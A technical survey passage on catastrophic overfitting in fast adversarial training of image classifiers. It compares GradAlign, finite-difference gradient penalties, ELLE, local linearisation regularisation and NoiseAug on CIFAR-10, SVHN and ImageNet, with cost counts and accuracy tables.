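A random start lets FGSM training work at larger perturbation budgets but does not prevent the collapse. On CIFAR-10, with the recommended step size, it raises the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy is 0% at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, random-start FGSM already fails at 8/255. Early stopping preserves some robustness but often lowers clean accuracy considerably. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM with early stopping reaches 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10.

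Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with GradAlign at any budget up to 32/255. The largest budgets are useful only for testing stability, because a network trained at 32/255 classifies 23.07% of clean images correctly. At 16/255, GradAlign's robust accuracy is 28.88%, 4.4 points below PGD-10's. AutoAttack lowers GradAlign's accuracy to 20.56%.

These figures come from 1,000 test images. Niu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full test set and found 27.00% under PGD-50-10 and 18.56% under AutoAttack. The differences are about as large as one would expect by chance, since the standard error for 1,000 images is 1 to 1.5 points at these accuracies. They also trained a much larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, at 8/255. Random-start FGSM fell to 0%, while GradAlign reached 48.95% under PGD-50-10 and 46.15% under AutoAttack.

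GradAlign helps only where training with the attack alone would fail. PGD-2 does not collapse at 8/255, and adding GradAlign changed its robust accuracy from 48.43% to 47.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.28% to 47.02% on SVHN. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where PGD-2 alone averages 9.92%, PGD-2 with GradAlign reached 29.80%. At 12/255 on SVHN, PGD-2 with GradAlign reached 31.26%, compared with 14.30% for PGD-2 alone and 24.04% for FGSM with GradAlign. The FGSM result is not much better than the 18.50% that a classifier gets by always choosing the most common digit.

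On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50 with plain FGSM, and it did not collapse at the usual budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Robust accuracy was 42.1% and 30.6% without GradAlign, and 41.4% and 30.5% with it. At 6/255, random-start FGSM collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%, while plain FGSM reached 20.6% and GradAlign 20.3%. This reverses the pattern on CIFAR-10, where a random start delays the collapse. They could not explain the reversal or repeat the runs with different random seeds. It is therefore unclear whether GradAlign would be useful on large images, where collapse may require a larger budget than anyone has tried with it.

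Nor does GradAlign cure robust overfitting, as the longer training runs described earlier showed.

### Does lost linearity cause the collapse?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to the loss of linearity, but they measured over whole epochs, so they cannot tell whether linearity or robustness goes first. Teymourian and colleagues tracked training batch by batch and found that gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, while accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825. Pan measured a related quantity, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped.

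*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports another early sign. Shortly before the collapse, a few training images have "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. This can't happen if the loss is linear within the budget.

The order of events fits the explanation, but something else could cause both the curvature and the collapse. The GradAlign experiments are stronger evidence because they change alignment directly. The collapse disappears when λ is large enough and returns in some runs when λ is small. This is good evidence that high alignment prevents catastrophic overfitting, at least when training includes FGSM examples.

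Low alignment need not lead to collapse. If the input gradients at two points are g = (1, 0.01) and h = (0.01, 1), their cosine is only 0.02, but all their entries are positive, so FGSM chooses the same perturbation at both points. A network could therefore have low alignment while FGSM still finds the worst perturbation.

In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar and Selvam (2022) trained a small five-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 16/255. With GradAlign, gradient alignment stayed high and robustness never declined. Without it, robustness kept rising after alignment had dropped considerably, then declined, and eventually recovered with alignment close to zero. They conclude that high local linearity is probably sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but not necessary.

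Their evidence that it isn't necessary is rather weak. The dip and recovery took about 40 epochs, whereas catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet-18 takes less than one, so the small network may have had a different problem. They also measured robustness only with PGD-10 on 1,000 images. When the loss is very curved, a ten-step attack may miss perturbations that a stronger attack would find, so part of the recovery may not be real. A test with PGD-50-10 or AutoAttack would help settle this.

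Several papers from 2026 propose other causes. Teymourian and colleagues blame the fixed size of the perturbations, and call the result epsilon overfitting. They varied the FGSM step size on a collapsed network and found that accuracy was high at 6/255 but much lower at 2/255, even though the smaller step stays closer to the clean image. The network had learned to classify images correctly at the distances where training placed its examples, but not in between. On this account, training with a fixed step size produces the curvature that GradAlign penalises, so the two explanations are compatible.

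Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern appears in the image. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a pattern that reveals the class, and that the network learns to recognise it through a separate pathway. A collapsed ResNet-18 trained at 16/255 correctly classified 80.80% of clean images and 76.62% of FGSM examples, but no PGD-10 examples. They added a training term based on the distance between each perturbation and the average pattern for its class. With this term, random-start FGSM training no longer collapsed, and the network's final accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.76%. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images also helped, but only temporarily.

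A network that detects such a pattern must respond differently to an FGSM example than to nearby images without the pattern, which implies a curved loss. The backdoor account, epsilon overfitting and Pan's account of weights drifting where the training loss barely changes mainly concern what causes the network to collapse. None of them gives a strong reason to doubt that FGSM fails after the collapse because the loss has become too curved. If they are right, though, GradAlign treats a late stage of the problem, and a method that needs less computation might act earlier.

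### The price of differentiating two gradients

Evaluating Ω requires only two input gradients, but training on it requires their derivatives with respect to the weights. Write a = g/‖g‖ and b = h/‖h‖ for the two directions and c for their cosine. The chain rule gives

∇_θ Ω = −M(x) · (b − ca)/‖g‖ − M(x + η) · (a − cb)/‖h‖

M is the same matrix of mixed second derivatives as in Drucker and Le Cun's penalty, but evaluated at two different images. Each product needs its own double backpropagation. When the gradients are parallel, a = b and c = 1, so both vectors are zero and the penalty contributes nothing to the weight update.

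An implementation could save work by treating one gradient as a constant, which would remove one of the two products. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define Ω without this restriction, but their appendix on training details does not specify whether the code differentiates both gradients. Counting operations gives a clue. For a network with L layers, double backpropagation takes about 6L operations per image, so doing it twice takes 12L. Training on the FGSM example, which can reuse g, adds 3L. The total is 15L, three times the 5L of efficient FGSM training. Holding one gradient constant would reduce the total to 11L, or 2.2 times as much as efficient FGSM training.

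The measured slowdown is about a factor of three on an NVIDIA V100 graphics card. This suggests that the code differentiates both gradients, though other overheads could also explain the difference. The first version of the paper gave a factor of two, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion corrected to three in their reply to reviewers, according to the published conference reviews. On ImageNet the slowdown was also about a factor of three, and they had to cut the batch size from 224 to 180 images in one stage of training and from 128 to 100 in another to save memory.

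Niu and colleagues describe GradAlign as three to four times slower than random-start FGSM. In their table of rounded times, FGSM takes about 2 times as long as standard training, GradAlign 8 times and PGD-10 11 times. A three- to fourfold slowdown over FGSM corresponds to six to eight passes per batch, the same as PGD-5 to PGD-7.

This makes GradAlign hard to recommend at 8/255, where PGD-2 takes three passes and is slightly more robust. At 16/255 it is more reliable than PGD-2 and needs less computation than PGD-10, but the fair comparison would be with PGD-5 or PGD-7, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test. One reviewer asked for a comparison with PGD-3. Another worried that GradAlign could be slower than multi-step PGD and preferred early stopping.

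Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested speeding up GradAlign by running the computations in parallel and by applying the penalty to only part of each batch. Applying it to a quarter of the images would reduce the operation count to 7.5L, close to the 7L of efficient PGD-2. They did not test whether such a sparse penalty would still prevent the collapse. Their larger hope was to avoid double backpropagation altogether.

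## Replacing gradients with differences in the loss

The slope of a function is the limit of a ratio of differences, so a program can estimate the size of the input gradient by comparing the loss at two nearby images. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, build a penalty from this estimate. Let g be the input gradient at the image x, ‖g‖ its length and h a small step size. The penalty is

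R̂(θ) = ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)², where d = g/‖g‖

The vector d has length 1 and points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so the ratio inside the square is close to ‖g‖, and R̂ is close to Drucker and Le Cun's penalty R = ‖g‖². *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) had already suggested estimating the gradient norm this way.

### Why ordinary backpropagation is enough

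A training step starts with a forward and a backward run at x, which give g and hence d. The program then "detaches" d, which means that it treats d as a list of fixed numbers and forgets how it computed them. It runs the network forward at z = x + hd. Both ℓ(z) and ℓ(x) are now ordinary losses at fixed inputs, so the chain rule gives

∇_θ R̂ = (2q/h) · (∇_θ ℓ(z) − ∇_θ ℓ(x)), where q = (ℓ(z) − ℓ(x))/h

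The right-hand side contains only ordinary weight gradients. The difference between two of them replaces the product of d and M, the matrix of mixed second derivatives.

Detaching d ignores how the true direction changes with the weights, but the resulting error is small and shrinks in proportion to h. Because d has fixed length, any small change in it is at right angles to d and therefore to g. Such a change leaves the product of d and g, which equals ‖g‖, the same to first order.

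Finite differences also have an advantage in ReLU networks, where backpropagation through an exact gradient penalty misses the jumps in slope between linear regions. For a single unit with output max(0, x + b), the slope jumps from 0 to 1 when x + b passes zero. The difference quotient instead rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x + b goes from −h to 0, so its derivative there is 1/h, which gives training a gradient to use. However, only images within a distance h of a border between linear regions provide this gradient, so a very small h makes it rare and large.

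### Choosing the step size

The scalar example from the discussion of double backpropagation (w = 2, x = 0.5, y = 1) shows how h affects the penalty. The gradient is negative, so d = −1 and the second point is 0.5 − h. With h = 0.1, the loss rises from 0.3133 to 0.3711, and the penalty is (0.0578/0.1)² = 0.335. With h = 0.01, the penalty is 0.294, which is closer to the exact value of 0.289.

The table also lists the derivative of the penalty with respect to w, which training uses. The last column gives the penalty after rounding both losses to half precision, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory.

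| Step h | Penalty | Derivative with respect to w | Penalty from rounded losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.335 | 0.121 | 0.335 |
| 0.01 | 0.294 | 0.082 | 0.288 |
| 0.001 | 0.290 | 0.078 | 0.238 |
| 0.0001 | 0.289 | 0.078 | 0 |
| Exact | 0.289 | 0.078 | – |

At h = 0.1 the penalty is 16% too high, but its derivative is 55% too high. This truncation error comes from the curvature of the loss. With H as the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, the penalty expands to

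R̂ ≈ ‖g‖² + h · ‖g‖ · dᵀHd

The extra term grows with h and depends on the weights differently from the rest of the expression, so it distorts the derivative more than the value.

Rounding error, by contrast, grows as h shrinks. Half-precision numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are 0.00024 apart. At h = 0.01 the two losses differ by about 22 of these gaps, at h = 0.001 by two, and at h = 0.0001 they round to the same number, so the penalty vanishes. If u is the largest rounding error in one loss and C is the curvature along d, the error in the quotient is at most about hC/2 + 2u/h. This bound is smallest at h = 2√(u/C), which is about 0.025 here in half precision and 0.0003 in ordinary 32-bit precision. Mixed-precision software often computes the final loss in 32 bits, but this doesn't undo rounding in earlier layers.

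These numbers do not carry over directly to images, because h measures the length of the whole change. For attacks with a limit per pixel, Finlay and Oberman use d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of pixel values, which makes the penalty approximate the squared L1 norm divided by N. They set h to 0.01 and report no results for other values. A CIFAR-10 image has N = 3,072, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1, each value changes by 0.01/√3072 = 0.00018, about a twentieth of one brightness level. Half-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0005 apart, so adding such a change to an image already stored in half precision would leave values above 0.5 unchanged.

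The truncation error may even be useful. Finlay and Oberman define ω(ε) as the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within a distance ε, and show that

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ‖v‖ · ‖g‖ + ω(ε) for every v no longer than ε

A small gradient therefore protects the network only if ω is small too. The error of the difference quotient is at most ω(h)/h, and the paper argues that training on R̂ also reduces ω. But at h = 0.01, this training directly constrains ω only very close to the image. The experiments also do not include a matching network trained with the exact penalty, so they do not measure the benefit.

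A larger step turns the penalty into something close to adversarial training. If h = ε√N, or 1.74 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the second point is exactly the FGSM example. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, had worked out this connection for an earlier finite-difference method. They subtract the weight gradient at x from the one at a shifted image x̂ and divide by the step φ. With a penalty of strength λ, the total update follows

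(1 − λ/φ) · ∇_θ ℓ(x) + (λ/φ) · ∇_θ ℓ(x̂)

For the L1 penalty, x̂ is an FGSM example. If φ = λ, the first term vanishes and the method trains only on FGSM examples. Gradient regularisation and single-step adversarial training are thus the same procedure with different step sizes, and the curvature of the loss is no longer negligible at the larger step.

### Counting the passes

Ororbia and colleagues' method takes two passes. The first computes the input gradient and the weight gradient at x together, and the second computes the weight gradient at x̂. For a network with L layers, the two passes take about 6L operations, counted the same way as for double backpropagation.

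Finlay and Oberman also describe their method as two regular passes, but it takes 2⅓. Their penalty multiplies each image's weight gradients by its own factor q, which is known only after the forward run at z, so the method needs a second backward run through the network at x. The input gradient takes 2L, the forward run at z takes L, and the two weight-gradient runs take 4L. The total is 7L, the same as efficient PGD-2.

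Finite differences do not reduce the number of operations, since exact double backpropagation for the same penalty takes only about 6L. In practice, though, Finlay and Oberman found them roughly 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. This is probably because software libraries run ordinary backward passes more efficiently than they differentiate them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used double backpropagation on ImageNet at 2.5 times the standard training time, although Finlay and Oberman had written that it does not scale to large networks.

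### Thirty-three hours on ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four consumer graphics cards. Training took 20.3 hours without a penalty, 32.6 hours with a weak one and 33.9 hours with a strong one. These are increases of 61% and 67%, although they describe the increase as 50%. On CIFAR-10, training took 2.5 times as long with the penalty.

The stronger penalty improved robustness to small perturbations. At a budget of 2/255, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses for 47.2% of attacked images, compared with 9.8% for the undefended network. At 8/255 the figures were 4.1% and 1.1%, so neither network offered much protection. On clean images, the penalty lowered this top-five accuracy from 93.1% to 89.7%. The comparison included no adversarially trained network, because standard multi-step training would have taken too long. Andriushchenko and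 Flammarion later reached 42.1% at 2/255 with plain FGSM training of a ResNet-50, counting only the first guess.

The CIFAR-10 experiments do include adversarial training. Accuracy under attack in the table is for 1,000 images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Hours | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.06 | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% |
| Finite-difference penalty, λ = 0.1 | 5.22 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% |
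| Finite-difference penalty, λ = 1 | 5.15 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% |
| PGD-7 at 2/255 | 10.82 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 12.10 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% |

Finlay and Oberman report that adversarial training has an advantage of about 5 percentage points. That holds for the network trained at 2/255, which beats the stronger penalty in all three accuracy columns but takes twice as long to train. The penalty falls 12.7 points short of the network trained at 8/255 at that budget. These are still good results for a gradient penalty on a ReLU network trained without adversarial examples. A comparison with PGD-2 would have been more informative, since PGD-2 takes about as many operations as the penalty.

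### Checks for gradient masking

Penalties that shrink gradients often make a network look more robust than it is. If the network learns the staircase described earlier, attacks that follow the gradient get stuck even though adversarial examples exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images from each dataset with four methods and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The methods were PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack (which optimises a loss based on the decision boundary), the Boundary attack (which uses no gradients) and the LogBarrier attack (which also searches far from the image). PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other attacks did so for a significant share. Using PGD alone would therefore have made the networks look somewhat more robust than they are.

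They also estimated ω by sampling. Within a distance of 0.5, measured as the length of the whole perturbation, the loss on CIFAR-10 exceeded its linear approximation by up to 1.80 in the undefended network, and by up to 0.02 both in one trained with the strong penalty and in one trained with PGD-7 at 8/255. Finally, they applied randomised smoothing, which proves a minimum accuracy for a classifier that averages its predictions over many noisy copies of an image. At a radius of 0.25, the proven accuracy was 53% with the penalty and 10% without it, while two methods designed for such proofs reached 60% and 74%.

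Together, these checks make severe masking unlikely on CIFAR-10. However, the sampled ω can miss rare steep places, the proof applies to the averaged classifier instead of the original network, and the experiments predate AutoAttack.

### Testing linearity with three random points

Finite differences of the loss can also replace GradAlign's comparison of two gradients, but not directly. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) calculate that estimating both gradients pixel by pixel would take 6,146 evaluations for one CIFAR-10 image. An estimator that needs fewer evaluations multiplies a single random direction by the change in loss along it. But GradAlign's cosine similarity then depends only on the sign of that change, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere.

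Their own method, ELLE (Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement), avoids gradients in the penalty entirely. It draws two random points xₐ and x_b from within the budget around x, and a random number α between 0 and 1. It then compares the loss at a point on the line between them with the value that a straight line would predict:

E = (ℓ(x_c) − (1 − α) · ℓ(xₐ) − α · ℓ(x_b))², where x_c = (1 − α) · xₐ + α · x_b

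The training objective is ℓ(x + δ) + λE, where δ is an FGSM perturbation. If the loss is linear within the perturbation budget, E is zero for every choice of points.

In the scalar example, let the two points be 0.4 and 0.6 and let α = 0.5. The losses are 0.3711 and 0.2633, and their average is 0.3172. The loss at the midpoint is 0.3133, so the gap is 0.0039 and E is about 0.000015. Because E is so small, ELLE needs a large coefficient λ, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend values between 4,000 and 20,000.

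For a smooth loss and v = xₐ − x_b, they show that

E ≈ (α(1 − α)/2 · vᵀHv)²

The penalty therefore measures curvature without computing second derivatives. At fixed curvature, it grows with the fourth power of the budget, so doubling the budget makes it 16 times larger. The budget sets the distance between the points, so there is no h to choose. In ReLU networks, H does not capture the bends at the borders between linear regions, but E reflects them when they lie between the points.

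Random directions can miss the curvature that an attack exploits, because an attack follows one particular direction, which may be much more curved than the average. Averaged over random directions, vᵀHv equals 2ε²/3 times the sum of the diagonal entries of H, in which upward and downward curvature can cancel. Like GradAlign, ELLE relies on FGSM examples to make the network robust. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a network on house numbers with the penalty but without FGSM examples, its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 12/255 was 5.07%, compared with 32.17% with them.

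Another version uses one fewer point, with the FGSM example as x_b. It prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10, but its penalty can be zero even when the loss bends. This can happen when the FGSM example lies on the border between two linear regions, because a line from a random point to that example can stay within one region.

### ELLE's passes and timings

ELLE adds three passes, each forward and backward, to the two in FGSM training. The five passes take 14L operations, only slightly fewer than GradAlign's 15L, but the measured times differ much more. On an A100 graphics card, 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 5.06 minutes with FGSM, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. ELLE thus added 24% to FGSM's training time, although it uses 150% more passes.

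This is probably because the three extra points can go through the network in the same batch as the adversarial example, and a small network leaves much of an A100 idle. However, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also report little overhead for a WideResNet-28-10, which should leave less of it idle. They say their method's main limitation is the memory needed for the three extra points. On a GPU that is already full, ELLE could take nearly as long as GradAlign.

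The comparison with PGD-2 also depends on whether we count passes or measure time. ELLE uses as many passes as PGD-4, but its measured time is equivalent to about 2.5 passes, which is less than PGD-2's three.

### Where ELLE helps

The basic version of ELLE penalises curvature throughout training, including long periods without risk of collapse. ELLE-A, an adaptive version, starts with λ = 0. It raises λ to its maximum whenever E exceeds the mean of its past values by two standard deviations, and otherwise multiplies λ by 0.99 at each batch, which halves it about every 69 batches. Since catastrophic overfitting took about 75 batches in Pan's experiment, a check at every batch should be quick enough to catch it.

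The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs of training, averaged over three runs. N-FGSM, a method by Pau de Jorge and colleagues, adds random noise of up to twice the perturbation budget before the FGSM step and needs only two passes.

| Method | 8/255 | 16/255 | 26/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% | 10.00% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% | 11.71% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% | 12.25% |
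| N-FGSM | 44.81% | 20.59% | 10.96% |
| N-FGSM with ELLE-A | 45.05% | 20.48% | 12.03% |
| PGD-10 | 46.95% | 24.77% | 14.42% |

ELLE-A is about as robust as GradAlign at 8/255 and 16/255, so the random points are an adequate substitute for gradients. But N-FGSM, which uses no regulariser, is slightly more robust than either. The figures at 26/255 mean little in practice, because guessing gives 10% accuracy.

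The main argument for ELLE is its stability in longer training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs and tested it with 20-step PGD. At 8/255, N-FGSM was more accurate than ELLE, with 41.86% against 39.41%. At 16/255 it fell behind, with 13.75% against 18.82%, and at 26/255 it collapsed to 0% while ELLE kept 14.25%. In 1,000-epoch runs at 18/255 and above, ELLE showed robust overfitting but did not collapse.

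On ImageNet the benefit is small. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 42.61% with plain FGSM and 41.49% with ELLE-A. At 8/255, plain FGSM partly collapsed, to 5.23%, while ELLE-A reached 12.40%. N-FGSM alone reached 13.32%, and adding ELLE-A raised this to 14.58%, a gain of about one standard deviation.

ELLE's large coefficient is a practical weakness. Teymourian and colleagues warn that too high a value can make the weights overflow. They used λ = 1,000, at which Abad Rocamora and colleagues had seen the basic version collapse on CIFAR-10. A later paper, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), reports that methods that train on calculated bounds for the network's outputs matched or beat ELLE-A on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 20/255 and above, but did markedly worse on CIFAR-100.

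### The local linearisation regulariser

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalise the error of the linear approximation at the adversarial example itself:

J = λ · |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ₓℓ(x)|

This tests the loss in the direction that matters for the attack, whereas ELLE tests it in random directions. However, the last term contains the input gradient, and the derivative of that term with respect to the weights is Mδ, so training on J as written requires double backpropagation.

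A program could avoid double backpropagation by detaching ∇ₓℓ(x). The linear prediction then becomes a fixed target, and the weight update uses only ∇_θℓ(x + δ) − ∇_θℓ(x), with a plus or minus sign. Training can adjust the two losses to fit the prediction but gets no signal to adjust the slope, which changes what the network learns. Li and Yu do not specify which version they used.

Their timings favour the detached version but are not conclusive. An epoch took 1.5 minutes, compared with 1.3 for FGSM and 3.3 for GradAlign. Counting operations for their attack and training step gives about 11L with double backpropagation and 9L without it, or 2.2 and 1.8 times the count for efficient FGSM training. The measured time ratio to FGSM, 1.15, is well below both.

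At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 49.6% accuracy under PGD-50-10, against 46.8% for GradAlign, but under AutoAttack its lead shrank to 0.2 points (44.3% against 44.1%). Adding flooding, a separate technique that stops the training loss from falling below a set level, raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 45.8%. Removing the linearity penalty from this version lowered it to 42.2%, so the penalty seems to help.

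Li and Yu claim to match ten-step adversarial training with 3% of the computation. Part of that reduction comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 100. Each epoch of their method takes 11% as long as one of the ten-step method in their table.

### Extra points without a second attack

Finlay and Oberman's penalty gets its extra input by taking one gradient step from the image, ELLE draws its points at random, and the local linearisation regulariser reuses the clean image and the adversarial example that training already needs. None of them runs a second iterative attack, so the computation the regulariser adds does not depend on the number of attack steps. For example, adding ELLE to PGD-10 training would raise the total from 11 passes to 14, while training on a second, independent PGD-10 example would raise it to 22.

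## LogitAlign and NoiseAug: aligning outputs, then dropping the alignment

LogitAlign is a regulariser that compares the network's outputs for two adversarial examples, one made from an image and one from a noisy copy of it. Niu and colleagues devised it as a simpler version of GradAlign, which needs double backpropagation because it compares input gradients at an image and a noisy copy. They then found that they could leave out the comparison too. The resulting method, NoiseAug, is FGSM training on noisy images and takes no more passes than plain FGSM training.

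### Comparing outputs after two attacks

For an image x with label y, LogitAlign draws random noise η and attacks both the image and its noisy copy with FGSM:

δ₁ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y; θ)) and δ₂ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x + η, y; θ))

Let p be the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x + δ₁, and q the list for x + η + δ₂. The training objective is

ℓ(x + δ₁, y; θ) + KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p_C ln(p_C/q_C)

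The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree and positive otherwise. Despite the method's name, the divergence compares probabilities rather than logits, so adding the same number to all the logits does not change its value.

Take three classes, of which the first is correct, and let p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Then

KL(p ‖ q) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.0851

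The ordinary loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.3567, which brings the total to 0.442. The derivative of the KL term with respect to the noisy copy's logits is q − p = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so gradient descent raises the first logit and lowers the other two. Ordinary backpropagation passes this gradient to the weights, because δ₁ and δ₂ stay fixed during the update.

The KL term does not use the label. If the network gives two adversarial examples the same wrong output distribution, the divergence between them is zero, so the ordinary loss has to train the network to classify them correctly.

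### Why outputs might stand in for gradients

FGSM builds adversarial examples from the gradients that GradAlign aligns, so Niu and colleagues conjecture that comparing the network's outputs for the finished examples might work equally well.

The two penalties are not equivalent, though. In the earlier one-weight model (w = 2, x = 0.5, y = 1), the input gradient always has the same direction, so GradAlign's penalty is zero. With a budget of 0.1 and noise of +0.1, the two adversarial examples lie at 0.4 and 0.5, where the model gives the correct label probabilities of 0.690 and 0.731. The divergence between these outputs is 0.004, so LogitAlign also penalises a steep loss, which GradAlign does not. Conversely, LogitAlign does not penalise two perturbations in unrelated directions if they lower the network's confidence by the same amount.

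A more direct reason to expect the KL term to prevent catastrophic overfitting is that a collapsed network fails on perturbations that differ from its FGSM training examples, and the noisy copy supplies such a perturbation. Suppose a collapsing network has p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) but q = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The ordinary loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 1.187, so most of the loss now comes from a failure that plain FGSM training would miss.

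### Four passes and a single figure

Each of the two copies needs one pass for its attack and one for the weight update, so LogitAlign takes four passes with FGSM. In Niu and colleagues' timings, GradAlign takes about eight times as long as standard training, and they report that LogitAlign takes around half as long as GradAlign, which is consistent with four passes. Counting operations gives a smaller saving, 10L against 15L for a network with L layers, but the two copies can go through the network together in one larger batch.

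The only evidence for LogitAlign's robustness is one figure in a preprint, which plots clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-50-10 and shows LogitAlign slightly ahead of GradAlign. No AutoAttack results accompany it. The figure is reasonable evidence that a network can avoid the collapse without double backpropagation, but too little to rank the two methods. PGD-3 also takes four passes, so it would have been a natural comparison.

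### Replacing the comparison with the label

The step from LogitAlign to NoiseAug is small because the usual classification loss is itself a KL divergence. If we write the correct label as the probabilities (1, 0, 0), its divergence from q is 1 · ln(1/q₁) = −ln q₁, which is the cross-entropy loss for the noisy copy. In the first example above, this is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Training the noisy copy on its label is therefore the same as replacing the target p with the correct label. The derivative with respect to the noisy copy's logits changes from (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) to (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is larger and points in much the same direction.

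Niu and colleagues tested this with a mixture of two ordinary losses:

(1 − λ) · ℓ(x + δ₁, y; θ) + λ · ℓ(x + η + δ₂, y; θ)

Here λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is plain FGSM training, which collapses. Raising λ made the collapse less severe, and at λ = 1 accuracy was comparable to LogitAlign's. Setting λ = 1 also removes the first term, which eliminates the attack on the clean image and one of the two training passes. The resulting method, NoiseAug, takes two passes in total. Single-step training can therefore drop the second adversarial example, as long as the one it keeps starts from a noisy image.

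NoiseAug resembles FGSM with a random start, but it counts the noise as part of the image rather than part of the attack, so the budget applies only to the step that follows. The earlier image has two pixels at 120 and 60, and noise of (+15, −9) moves them to 135 and 51. With a budget of 8 levels and gradient signs (+, −), the FGSM step then moves them to 143 and 43. A random start would have limited the noise to 8 levels and clipped the final result so that the pixels moved no further than 128 and 52.

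### Results on CIFAR-10

Niu and colleagues used noise of up to three times the budget in either direction. The table shows their results at 16/255 for a ResNet-18, averaged over five runs on the full test set.

| Training method | Passes | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 74.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 71.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | about 8, from timings | 59.06% | 27.00% | 18.56% |
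| NoiseAug | 2 | 59.18% | 29.40% | 21.24% |
| PGD-2 with NoiseAug | 3 | 59.08% | 30.72% | 23.02% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 60.86% | 32.86% | 25.48% |

NoiseAug beats GradAlign by 2.4 points under PGD-50-10 and 2.7 under AutoAttack, at the same clean accuracy. The standard deviations between runs are all below half a point, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. At 8/255 the lead under AutoAttack is only 0.7 points (44.48% against 43.76%). A WideResNet-28-10 trained at 8/255 reached 47.24% with NoiseAug and 46.15% with GradAlign. On house numbers at 12/255, NoiseAug reached 23.04% and GradAlign 19.64%.

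The PGD-2 row may be the most useful in practice. Without noise, PGD-2 was again unreliable at this budget and averaged only 11.78% under PGD-50-10. Adding noise made it reliable without extra computation and brought it within 2.5 points of PGD-10 under AutoAttack, using three passes where PGD-10 uses eleven.

### How much noise

Niu and colleagues varied the noise and tried uniform and Gaussian distributions. Uniform noise of up to ±kε has a standard deviation of kε/√3, so the two kinds can be compared by standard deviation. The table orders their results at 16/255 this way.

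| Noise | Standard deviation | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ±ε | 0.58ε | 61.02% | 16.36% | 11.48% |
| Gaussian | 1.00ε | 62.44% | 28.74% | 20.30% |
| Uniform, ±2ε | 1.15ε | 62.10% | 28.30% | 20.46% |
| Uniform, ±3ε | 1.73ε | 59.18% | 29.40% | 21.24% |
| Gaussian | 2.00ε | 59.30% | 29.62% | 20.66% |
| Uniform, ±4ε | 2.31ε | 57.94% | 28.56% | 20.94% |
| Gaussian | 3.00ε | 56.32% | 28.96% | 20.24% |
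| Gaussian | 4.00ε | 53.08% | 27.28% | 20.04% |

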